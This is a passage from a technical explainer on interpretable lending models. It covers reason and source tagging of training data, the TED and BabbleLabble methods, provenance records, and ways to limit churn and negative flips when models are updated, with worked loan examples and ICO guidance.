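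Some banks and insurers make decisions with a readable model but train an opaque "challenger" on the same data for comparison. Suppose the lender's additive model errs on 9.2% of applications and its challenger on 9.0%. With 10,000 applications a month, the additive model makes 20 more wrong decisions each month. The lender can examine the cases on which the two models differ, and might find that the additive model needs a term combining debt and time in the job. If the challenger's results influence real decisions, the ICO expects the lender to document the challenger and hold it to the same standards of explanation as the main model.

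### Retraining a readable model

Retraining can invalidate the lender's advice even when the model is readable. If retraining lowers the debt curve at £6,000 from −0.5 to −0.8, the applicant who paid off £4,000 will score 1.3 instead of 1.6, and the lender will refuse her again. The loan officer can explain both refusals exactly, but could not have predicted the second from the old curve.

Having many good models to choose from makes it easier to find a readable one, but it also causes churn. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find most readable. However, nobody makes that choice at a lender that retrains its model automatically.

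Curves also depend on which other features the model uses. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of features correlated with it. If the lender added savings to its model, for example, the income curve might flatten because people with high incomes tend to save more. Someone comparing the two versions could wrongly conclude that income had become less relevant to repayment.

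Readability does make such changes easier to notice. Before release, the lender can overlay the old and new debt curves, see that the value at £6,000 has fallen by 0.3, and check whether recent loans justify the fall. Two rule lists are harder to compare, because the new one may contain different conditions in a different order. The ICO asks organisations to record how each version of a model differs from the last and how this affects its outputs. The lender would have to test separately, with people, whether loan officers predict decisions better when they can read the model.

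## Tagging training data with reasons and sources before supervised learning

A readable model's decisions can be explained by its inputs and weights, but a loan officer or an applicant may not think in those terms. A lender can also prepare for explanations earlier, while people are labelling the training data. Labellers can add a reason tag, which records why a label applies, and a source tag, which records where an example came from. The lender can then store these tags for reference or train the model to predict them along with the label.

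### Asking labellers for reasons

The ICO's *Task 2*, the section on data in the regulator's guidance on explaining AI decisions, advises organisations to ask labellers to give reasons for their labels. For example, a labeller would complete the sentence "this x-ray contains a tumour because…". When the system later detects a tumour in a new x-ray, staff can look up the most similar training images and use the recorded reasons to help explain the decision.

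When the model refuses an application, staff at the lender might look up the five most similar past applications. If officers refused all five and gave debt as the reason for four, debt is a plausible explanation for the new refusal too. In *Explainable AI*, Nauck (2020), BT's head of AI research, suggests also asking whether there are enough similar cases, whether the new one resembles only an outlier, and how often a different decision would have been correct.

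The recorded reasons help only if cases that are close together in the model also look alike to an officer. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test on photographs of skin lesions. A person without medical expertise sorted the images into 47 groups of similar-looking lesions, and the researchers used the group as the reason tag. They predicted a new image's group from those of the nearest training images in a neural network's internal representation. The prediction was right 26% of the time when the network had learned only the diagnoses, and about 44% of the time when it had learned the groups. On this evidence, training on the tags makes them considerably more useful than just storing them.

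According to CMS's *Explaining AI decisions*, the ICO published the guidance on 20 May 2020, following a draft in December 2019. The ICO worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Their *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO has had a legal duty since 12 May 2026 to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, but the code will probably not take effect until 2027.

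### Preparing reliable tags

The lender first has to choose an audience for its explanations. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) distinguish four audiences in *TED*: people who make decisions with a system's help, people affected by those decisions, regulators, and the system's builders. The researchers expect affected people, such as loan applicants, to need the simplest reasons, without industry terms or formulas.

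The lender then writes a list of permitted reasons. For refusals, it could use Hind and colleagues' examples: insufficient salary, too much existing debt, insufficient job stability, and an incomplete application. All approvals can share one reason, that the applicant meets the conditions. No two reasons should mean the same thing, or some officers would choose "insufficient salary" and others "salary too low" for identical cases.

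Many applicants will fail for more than one reason. If officers could record any combination of the four refusal reasons, there would be $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible refusal tags, and some would be too rare to learn from. The lender could instead tell officers to check the reasons in a fixed order and record only the first that applies. This makes the tags more consistent, but an applicant who fixes the first problem may then discover a second.

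Written instructions should settle borderline cases, for instance by defining "too much debt" as more than £8,000. Before officers tag real files, they can practise on applications for which the credit manager has already agreed the answers. An officer who often gets these wrong needs more training. If most officers get the same application wrong, the instructions are probably at fault.

To measure agreement, two officers tag the same 100 refused applications without seeing each other's answers. Suppose the first gives debt as the reason for 75 of them and the second for 70. They both choose debt for 65 and both choose something else for 20, so if we ignore which other reason they chose, they agree on 85%. Some of this agreement would occur even if they assigned their tags at random. Both would choose debt with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, and both would choose something else with probability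 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which gives a chance agreement of 0.60. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.625$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The officers achieved 62.5% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Their observed agreement of 85% is higher because debt is so common a reason that they would often have agreed on it by chance. Kappa can't show that the tags are right, since two officers who learned from the same manager may make the same mistake.

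The officers should discuss the 15 applications on which they disagreed. If the instructions were unclear, the lender can rewrite them and have the affected applications retagged. Otherwise a third officer can decide. The lender should keep the original tags as well as the final one, so that later readers can see the reason was disputed.

Finally, the lender should record who wrote each tag, when, under which version of the instructions, and whether the tag came from a person, a rule or a language model. In its checklist, the ICO asks organisations to label their data with what it is, where it is from and why they included it.

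### Predicting the label and the reason together

Hind and colleagues at IBM call their method TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions). They compare it to training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the officer past applications, gives the right decision for each and explains it. The officer learns to make decisions and to give the same kind of reasons.

TED adds a reason $E$ to the features $X$ and the label $Y$ of each training example. In the simplest version, a program merges the label and the reason into a single class, and any standard classification algorithm can learn to predict that class from the features. For the lender, one approval reason and four refusal reasons make five classes:

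| Class to predict | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Meets the conditions |
| 2 | Refuse | Insufficient salary |
| 3 | Refuse | Too much existing debt |
| 4 | Refuse | Insufficient job stability |
| 5 | Refuse | Incomplete application |

If the model predicts class 3 for a new applicant, the software splits it back into a refusal and the reason "too much existing debt". The model cannot pair an approval with that reason, because no class combines the two. It also cannot output a reason that isn't on the list, even if a new kind of problem appears.

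Merging the classes can distort the decision if the lender takes the most probable class. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 35% probability of approval, 30% of refusal for debt, 20% for salary, 10% for job stability and 5% for an incomplete application. Approval is the most probable class, but the refusals add up to 65%. The lender should therefore add the probabilities for each decision first, choose refusal, and then give debt as the most probable reason.

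### What the TED experiments measured

The IBM researchers lacked suitable datasets in which experts had written reasons for their decisions, so in their first experiments they generated the reasons from rules. For tic-tac-toe, they labelled 4,520 board positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons: to win, to block the opponent, to create a threat, or to take an empty square. For lending, they used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, which FICO published with a record of whether each borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments.

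The table below shows the results from these two experiments and from Codella and colleagues' skin-lesion study. The skin-lesion results are for the variant with the best label accuracy.

| Data | Origin of the reasons | Label accuracy without reasons | Label accuracy with reasons | Reason accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Four rules | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| FICO credit applications | Two rules learned from data | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
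| Skin lesions | Groups formed by a non-expert | 70.5% | 73.3% | 33.7% |

The 99% accuracies on the credit data measure how well a random forest can recover two short rules from their own output, not how well it can predict who repays. The rules agreed with only 72% of the real repayment outcomes. TED needs consistent labels and reasons, so the researchers changed the labels that contradicted the rules, about 28% of the total. The eight reasons also came from the rules. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies may be artificially high.

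The skin lesions are a harder test because a person formed the groups by eye. The variant that predicted labels most accurately gave the wrong reason about two-thirds of the time. The variant that predicted reasons most accurately got 45% of them right, but its label accuracy fell to 65%. About 67% of all the images showed harmless moles, so always answering "harmless" would have been about as accurate on the labels.

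Codella and colleagues also tried to predict how pleasant a molecule smells, using other perceived qualities, such as sour or musky, as reasons. Accuracy on 69 test molecules rose from 52% (36 correct) to 65% (45 correct). But the 49 people who rated these qualities were describing the smells, not explaining why they found them pleasant, and 65% was the best result from more than 20 settings.

A lender may need more than five classes and may not have a reason for every past decision. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) examined both problems in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*. They again generated reasons from rules, for the FICO data and for records on 9,999 employees who might leave their company. One of the researchers, a manager with 17 years' experience, had written the employee rules with help from an algorithm. These rules are the closest the IBM experiments came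 to expert reasons, but he wrote general rules and did not explain individual cases.

Random forests remained almost perfectly accurate on the FICO data as the number of reasons rose above 30. LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, became unstable, and its average reason accuracy fell to about 50% in some settings. Adding reasons could also reduce its label accuracy by as much as 40%. A lender that uses boosted trees should test its model with and without reasons before adopting the method.

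The researchers used the examples that had reasons to train a model that predicted missing reasons from the features and the label. They then trained TED on the real and predicted reasons together. Accuracy fell only slightly when 10% of the examples had reasons, and moderately when 1% did. If the 10% result held for the lender, officers would have to tag only 1,000 of 10,000 applications. However, Hind and colleagues suggest that few examples may have been enough because the reasons followed simple logic, and officers' reasons may be less regular.

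### Turning written explanations into labels

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock et al., 2018) describes BabbleLabble, a system that uses reasons to reduce the number of labels people have to provide. A person labels a few examples and explains each label in a sentence. For example, someone identifying married couples in news articles might write that the answer is true because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name.

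A program turns each sentence into candidate rules. It discards any rule that mislabels the example the person was explaining, gives every example the same label, or duplicates another rule. The remaining rules label thousands more examples. Where they conflict, a statistical model estimates how reliable each one is, and a classifier then trains on the combined labels. In the same way, an officer who refused someone "because her debt is more than a third of her income" would give the lender a rule to apply to every unlabelled application in its archive.

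The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false findings. For identifying married couples, 30 explanations gave a score of 50.1, compared with 41.8 for 3,000 ordinary labels and 55.0 for 10,000. For identifying chemicals that cause diseases, 30 explanations scored about the same as 1,000 labels. For identifying interactions between proteins, 30 explanations scored about the same as only 150 labels, and 300 labels did better. The disease explanations came from someone who translated existing program rules into English, so they are weaker evidence about what people write unprompted.

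Hancock and colleagues claim that explanations are 5 to 100 times faster than labels, but they compare the number of inputs rather than the time spent. They found that 30 explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels. For proteins, explanations were therefore about 2.5 times faster, rather than 5.

### Whether the predicted reason produced the decision

A model can learn from people's reasons and still base its decisions on other features. In the disease task, the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of" were among the most important features in Hancock and colleagues' final classifier. Neither phrase came from the explanations, but the classifier learned them from the examples that the rules had labelled.

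TED models can do the same without any loss of accuracy. Suppose officers refuse everyone who owes more than £8,000 and tag these refusals "too much existing debt". In the lender's file, debt falls steadily as income rises, and these are also the applicants who earn less than £29,000. The model could learn to predict "refuse, too much existing debt" whenever income is below £29,000. It would get every label and reason in the file right without using debt. An applicant with an income of £28,000 and a debt of £10,000 could pay off everything she owed, reapply, and still be refused for "too much existing debt".

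High reason accuracy therefore shows that a model gives the reasons an expert would give, but not that those reasons produced its decisions. Hind and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and describe their aim as reproducing a human user's reasoning rather than probing the model's.

They defend this aim by arguing that the explanations suit their audience, because people who know the field wrote them at the right level. They also cite research in which people preferred simple, coherent explanations even over more likely ones. But because of this preference, a simple reason might satisfy the refused applicant even if it was wrong, and she might then spend a year paying off the wrong debt or looking for a better job.

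A better argument for TED is that its reasons are easy to check. Before anyone applies, an auditor can read every ground on which the lender might refuse a loan. When the model refuses an applicant for having too much debt, an officer can confirm that the applicant owes more than £8,000. The refusal is then justified under the lender's policy, whatever calculation led to it. We expect roughly the same of human officials, whose stated reasons we can compare with the rules and the facts but not with their brain activity.

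Justification may not be enough. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions would require organisations to help people understand "the specific aspects of their case that influenced" the outcome. A predicted reason alone doesn't show what influenced the outcome, so the lender would also have to run the agreement test by reducing the applicant's recorded debt to £8,000 and running the model again. If the model still refused her for too much debt, the reason wouldn't explain how the model made its decision. The software could run this test on every refusal and send failures to an officer before the applicant received a letter.

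### Late reasons, disagreement and cost

TED works best when the same person provides the label and the reason at the same time. The lender's training labels, however, record whether borrowers repaid. An officer can explain why she refused an application, but she may not know why a borrower she approved later defaulted. If she rereads his file, she will probably find something that looks like a warning, such as a recent change of job, even if the real cause was an illness that began after he got the loan. Hind and colleagues recognise this difficulty and leave it for future work.

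The lender could instead use the officers' past decisions as labels. The officers' reasons would then match the labels, but the model would learn to imitate the officers, including their mistakes and prejudices, rather than to predict repayment. Alternatively, the lender could keep its repayment model and train a second model to predict the officers' reasons. The two models might then disagree, for instance if the first refused an applicant for whom the second predicted "meets the conditions". An officer would have to examine such cases, because any refusal reason picked from the list would be an invented explanation.

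Disagreement between officers also limits how accurate the reasons can be. In their simulations, Hind and colleagues assumed that people vary most near a threshold. If $t$ is the usual debt limit and $s$ describes how much officers differ, the chance that an officer accepts a debt of $x$ is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(x-t)/s}}$$

With a limit of £8,000 and $s$ equal to £1,000, an officer would accept a debt of £10,000 about 12% of the time and a debt of £8,500 about 38% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as the researchers increased this variation, and random forests and LightGBM stayed nearly as accurate as a program that knew the original rules. This suggests that the models can tolerate random differences in judgement, but if two branches consistently applied different policies, the model would learn a mixture that neither branch used.

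Researchers disagree about how much time it takes to collect reasons. The IBM group reports that reasons add little or no time if people write them while labelling. Hancock and colleagues cite one of the same studies, from 2008, as finding that annotation time doubled, and their own timing supports this. A lender should budget for double the time. If a label takes one minute, labelling 10,000 applications takes 167 hours, and adding a reason to each takes another 167. Adding reasons to a tenth of them would take 17 hours. If the decisions already exist, officers have to reread the files, so each reason will take longer than it would have at the time of the decision.

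A language model could write the missing reasons more cheaply, but it would be explaining other people's decisions after the fact. If its input includes the decision, it can nearly always find something in the application that sounds like a reason for it. The lender could withhold the decisions, have the model tag the 100 applications that two officers have already tagged, and calculate kappa between its tags and theirs. A kappa well below the 0.625 between the two officers would be a good reason not to use the model. A similar value would suggest that the model can imitate the officers' choice of reasons, but not that it can identify what they were thinking.

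Language models are safer for writing tags that only have to identify something. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used one to write titles for web pages whose titles were missing or poor. A clumsy title still works as a source tag if no other document has it, but a wrong reason tag teaches the model being trained to give a wrong reason.

### Recording where the data came from

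Unlike reason tags, source tags help trace where data came from and where it was used. If a credit agency admits that a software fault made it count some loans twice, the lender needs to know which training examples contain that agency's figures, which model versions were trained on them and which decisions those versions made. For this purpose, the ICO recommends PROV, a standard vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for describing the origin of data.

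PROV links data, activities and the people or organisations responsible for them in a graph that software can search. At the lender, a refusal in April might link to the April model and to the applicant's debt figure. The model links to the training run that produced it, the run links to the file of past loans, and the file links to the credit agency and to the officers who tagged it. The lender can follow these links back from a refusal to its sources, or forward from a faulty figure to every refusal it may have affected. Because PROV is a shared standard, the links can continue into the agency's records.

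A datasheet describes a whole dataset instead of individual items. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. The creators of a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses it suits and who maintains it. The lender might note in its datasheet that the file contains no repayment records for applicants it refused. This would help an engineer decide whether to train on the file at all, whereas PROV would help with one disputed decision.

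Neither kind of record shows how the model used the data. The ICO states in its account of PROV that no work had yet used provenance to explain an AI model itself, and that organisations need to combine provenance with another method. PROV can show that the refused applicant's debt figure came from a particular agency and that the April model received it, but not how heavily the model weighted it.

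### Language models that cite their training data

Some researchers have tried to train language models with source tags, so that a model can name the training document behind an answer. A lender might want this for an assistant that answers customers' questions about early repayment and cites the relevant policy. Most systems that give citations search for documents when a user asks a question, and the model may then cite one of these documents while relying on what it learned in training.

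In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and continued training an existing model on the documents and identifiers together. They then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the documents, with each answer followed by the identifier of its source document. They tested it with questions about the remaining documents, whose identifiers had appeared only in the first stage.

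The researchers compared placing the identifier at the beginning of a document, at the end, or after every sentence. They also tried having the model recite the rest of the document between its answer and the identifier. Training software usually packs several documents into one sequence. In early experiments, this severely harmed citation because the model associated identifiers with the contents of neighbouring documents, so they blocked connections between documents. They also trained the model on reshuffled copies of each document because it learned facts poorly from a single version.

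The trained model cited sources reasonably well without becoming much worse at predicting text. But the 100,000 documents consisted of simple statements about invented people, such as where someone worked or was born, and each fact appeared in only one document. Real policies are longer and overlap, and they express the same fact in different ways.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. When each document ended with its title, models could cite passages they had memorised word for word, but they rarely learned to cite the source of a paraphrased fact. Repeating the title closer to each fact helped only slightly. The researchers then used a language model to write additional training examples, some with questions about a named document's contents and others with requests for the source of stated facts.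 This improved citation precision in every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points, on two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Citations were still improving when the additional text reached 16 times the length of the original documents, so good results may require a lot of training.

The software allowed the models to cite only titles from the collection, so they could not invent a document, but they could still cite the wrong one. Even a correct citation may not identify where the model learned the fact, because the models' original training probably included much of Wikipedia. For longer answers, the researchers checked whether the cited document supported the claim, not whether the model had learned the claim from it. The fictional documents are a better test of origin because the models could not have seen them before.

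A separate program can also look for the source after the model has answered. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained one to match answers with documents that they had added to the training data of nine language models. On average, it placed the right document among its top ten suggestions 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method, so an auditor would still miss the source of nearly half the answers. The right document supports the answer, but to show that the answer depended on it, engineers would have to retrain the model without that document and repeat the question. This is expensive for a language model, but a lender could easily retrain a four-parameter model without a disputed batch of loans.

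## Updating the model without unexpected changes in its decisions

Under its update plan, the lender rejects a new version that changes too many decisions, but then it has to keep using the old model. The lender can make rejections rarer by training each new version to stay close to the one it replaces. It also has to consider people who have adapted to the old version, such as loan officers who know its weaknesses and applicants who are following its advice.

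### Training towards the old outputs

Ordinary retraining tries to match the labels and ignores the version in use. To limit churn, engineers can add a second penalty:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{distance between new and old outputs}$$

The task loss measures errors on the labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much closeness to the old version matters. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary retraining, and a very large $\lambda$ makes the new version copy the old one.

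Distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs, achieves the same thing by changing the training targets. If $y$ is the true label, $g$ is the old version's output and $w$ is the weight on the old version, the target is

$$t = (1-w)\,y + w\,g$$

Suppose a past borrower repaid, so her label is 1, but the current version gives her only a 30% chance of repaying. If the current version's prediction has a weight of $w = 0.4$, her target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, instead of the 1 used in ordinary training. With the usual logarithmic penalties, training on these blended targets is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to $w/(1-w)$, or about 0.67.

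Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that, if a model is flexible enough, the most accurate version within a given churn limit has outputs that mix the true probabilities with the old outputs in this same way. The lender can therefore try several weights and keep the most accurate version that meets its limit. However, the proof measures churn by the distance between probabilities, so the lender still has to count how many decisions change.

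In one set of experiments, researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples, then added another 1,000 and retrained it. They compared methods by the lowest churn each achieved while being at least as accurate as a network retrained from scratch. Distillation reduced churn on all 12 tabular datasets, for example from 10.0% to 5.6% on "bank" and from 44.0% to 35.2% on "pollen". Starting from the old network's parameters was much less effective, reducing churn only to 8.4% on "bank". The researchers chose the best weights using test results, so a lender that had to choose its weight beforehand might do slightly worse.

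### Negative flips

Distillation discourages every change, including corrections. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) focuses on negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the paper, positive-congruent training means any method that tries to reduce both the overall error rate and the share of negative flips.

Their own method, focal distillation, penalises distance from the old output on every training example, but more heavily where the old version was right. The weight on example $i$ is

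$$\alpha + \beta \times \mathbf{1}[\text{old version right on } i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the weight is 6 where the old version was right and 1 where it was wrong.

The researchers trained two image classifiers of the same type on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The first had an error rate of 30.2%. The table shows how different ways of training the second affected its results.

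| Training of the new version | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on the labels of examples the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Distillation only where the old version was right | 31.5% | 5.3% |
| Equal distillation on all examples | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation, $\beta = 5$ | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Focal distillation, $\beta = 20$ | 33.6% | 6.9% |

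Copying the old version's outputs everywhere works better than ignoring its mistakes. Yan and colleagues explain that the new version has to learn the old one's general behaviour before it can reproduce the correct part. The last row shows that too strong a preference for the old version's successes can make both measures worse.

Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks, for both the old version and the new, reduced negative flips further, to 1.7%, but required about 16 times as many parameters. That would be impractical for a large image classifier, though a lender could easily average 16 small models.

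### Updates to language models

A lender usually gets its language model from a supplier and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for a task such as reading payslips. When the supplier releases a new base model, the lender has to train a new adapter, and the new combination may misread payslips that the old one read correctly. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found such errors, called negative flips, in every update of this kind they tested in *MUSCLE*.

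Echterhoff and colleagues train the new adapter further, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model being trained predicts the token correctly, training pulls it towards the output of the ordinary new version. Otherwise, training pulls it towards the old version's output, even if that is wrong too. They argue that repeating an old mistake is better than replacing it with a new one, because users may have learned to work around the old one.

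When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the method cut negative flips on a multiple-choice test of language understanding from 10.3% to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps because the final model combined knowledge from both versions. Part of the reduction in negative flips therefore comes from the model making fewer mistakes overall. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' mistakes were independent. This adjusted rate fell by only about 21%.

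The method helped less when the new base model was much better than the old one. In one such update, negative flips rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. In another, the old version solved only 3.4% of a set of maths problems. Learning from the old version reduced the new version's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0% and prevented almost no negative flips.

The lender could also keep the old version running and send it the requests on which the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of negative flips in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. No sign worked best everywhere. On one multiple-choice test, low confidence by the new model identified negative flips fairly well among questions the old model had answered correctly, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85. In ordinary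 use, though, nobody knows which questions the old model got right, and across all questions the AUCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one trial produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. This is weak evidence that the approach would help a lender, because the gain was so small and they chose the warning sign after seeing the results.

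An update to another part of the system can also cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips that occur after replacing the search component that finds documents for a language model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains an existing model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many of its correct answers become refusals.

### Preserving the old version's errors

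The main objection to all these methods is that a new version trained to resemble the old one may inherit its errors. Suppose 90% of a certain group of borrowers repay, but the present version estimates 60%. The lender requires 80%, so it wrongly refuses them. With a weight of 0.4 on the old version, plenty of data and a flexible model, the next version's estimate would be

$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.78$$

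The lender would still refuse these applicants. At the next update, 78% becomes the old output and the estimate rises to 85.2%, so the lender approves them a month later than with ordinary retraining. With a weight of 0.9, the error would shrink by only a tenth each month, and the lender would not approve them until the eleventh update. A lender that updates its model often can therefore use a moderate weight without a long delay, but a high weight could preserve an error for most of a year.

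Focal distillation addresses the objection by relaxing the penalty where the old version was wrong. If the old version would refuse everyone in this group, it is right only about the 10% who default, so the average weight on the group's examples is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. If it would approve everyone in another group with the same repayment rate, it is right about 90% of them, and the average weight is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. The new version therefore incurs a much smaller penalty for changing decisions about the first group.

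This answer depends on having labels, which the lender lacks for applicants it refused. Adding those applicants to the training data with the old outputs as their only targets would make an old error harder to correct, because nothing would move the estimates towards the truth. The lender should leave them out of the closeness penalty and instead get labels by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. Labels also have to be recent, since a decision that was right before a large employer closed may be wrong now.

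Even with good labels, avoiding negative flips can sacrifice too much accuracy. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the new version used a larger network and more training data. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.6% to 2.3% but raised the new version's error rate from 23.8% to 28.6%. The published figures imply that corrections fell from about 15.1 to 9.5 per 100 images. The method prevented about one new mistake for every five corrections it lost, which would leave most lenders worse off.

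Echterhoff and colleagues also mention the risk of bias but did not test it. If the labels are loan officers' past decisions, the old version's decisions that repeat the officers' prejudices will count as correct, and focal distillation will preserve those decisions most strongly. The lender would have to correct the labels first.

### People who have learned the old version's weaknesses

A loan officer may learn over a year of using a model to trust it on salaried applicants and check its recommendations on the self-employed. An update can make that knowledge misleading even if it improves the model's average accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and also described their experiment in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

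The researchers hired online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer or pay to have the correct answer computed. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and having the answer computed earned nothing overall. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The researchers generated the correct answers at random so that workers could not learn to judge the objects on their own.

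After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the update introduced no new errors, so it was compatible with what they had learned. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. For a third group, Marvin became more accurate but its pattern of errors didn't change.

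Workers with the incompatible update performed worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, while the compatible update improved performance. The payments show why. A worker who knew the original pattern perfectly would accept 80% of the answers and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all of the updated Marvin's errors fell on objects she trusted, her old habit would earn only

$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents}$$

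until she noticed the change. With a compatible update, the same habit would still earn 3.2 cents, and she could earn slightly more by learning which blue squares had become safe.

The game exaggerates some features of real work. Its errors followed a neat, visible pattern, and a loan officer might use her own knowledge to catch a bad recommendation. But the workers saw the result of every decision immediately, and their performance stabilised again after the disruption. A loan officer may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, by which time the lender has updated the model again.

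Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates on real data, including credit records. A logistic regression trained on 5,000 examples ranked borrowers better than one trained on 200, with an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.72. But it misjudged 34% of the cases that the old model had judged correctly. Adding a penalty for such errors made updates more compatible with the old model. Small gains in compatibility reduced performance little, but high compatibility could reduce it considerably more.

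Their preferred penalty is the same as the extra weight on labels in the ImageNet table, where it barely reduced negative flips. On their three datasets, it worked better than imitating the old outputs, probably because their old models had learned from only 200 examples and so gave poor outputs to imitate. The lender's situation is closer to Yan and colleagues', because its successive versions learn from nearly the same loans, but it should test both penalties.

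*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) goes further and fits the penalty to individual users. This might suit a personal assistant, but at a lender the same applicant could get different answers from two officers. It would be better to give every officer the same version of the model and a short note explaining, with examples, which kinds of applicants now get different recommendations.

### Advice that survives an update

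Keeping a new version close to the old one on average does not protect every applicant who is following the lender's advice. The ROAR method of Upadhyay and colleagues, which plans for the worst plausible update, looks for

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{\|\theta' - \theta\| \le \alpha} \; J(x', \theta')$$

Here $x'$ is the record the applicant should aim for, $\theta$ is the current model's parameters, and $\alpha$ is how much they might change. $J$ combines the effort needed to follow the advice with a penalty if the changed model $\theta'$ would reject her application.

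*Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes the procedure. Starting from the applicant's current record, the program finds the allowed change to the model's parameters that is worst for her, then adjusts the advice slightly to account for it. It repeats both steps until the advice stops changing. For a complex model, the search may miss the worst allowed change, so the advice can still fail after an update within the expected range.

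The extra debt that the refused applicant has to pay off depends largely on $\alpha$. Planning for a weight on debt of 0.7 instead of 0.5 added £1,715 to the original £4,000. If the lender promises to keep the weight at or below 0.55 while its advice to her is valid, the extra amount is only about £546. The lender has to limit the weight directly to keep this promise, because a penalty on the average change in outputs would not guarantee that the weight stays within the limit.

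ROAR's advice can be much more demanding than this example suggests. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that ROAR's advice changed at least half of an applicant's features and could require up to 30 times as much change as the rival's. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS arrest records, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data, which makes the advice impossible to follow. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's definition of the problem but proposes different algorithms.

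A simpler solution is for the lender to keep the model version that gave the advice and use it to reassess the applicant until a stated expiry date. She would then need no extra margin to guard against retraining, but the lender would bear the risk of approving some loans under an outdated rule.

### Revising the tags

The lender may also need to change its list of reason tags. It should keep the list fixed if the reasons still mean the same thing and only their frequency has changed. For instance, if more people have heavy debts, "too much existing debt" will appear more often but will still be accurate.

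A new tag makes sense when officers repeatedly see cases that no existing tag fits. Signs of this include frequent margin notes and officers agreeing less often on recent files. The lender should split a tag if the applicants it covers need different advice. For example, "insufficient job stability" might once have covered only people who had recently changed employers, but now also cover people who have driven for a delivery app for years and have irregular earnings. Waiting another six months would help the first group but not the second. These rules follow from the purpose of the tags, but experiments have not yet shown when a revision is worth the disruption.

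Suppose the lender adds "irregular income" and officers retag the same 100 refusals under the new list:

| Reason | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Too much existing debt | 40 | 40 |
| Insufficient salary | 30 | 22 |
| Insufficient job stability | 25 | 13 |
| Irregular income | – | 20 |
| Incomplete application | 5 | 5 |

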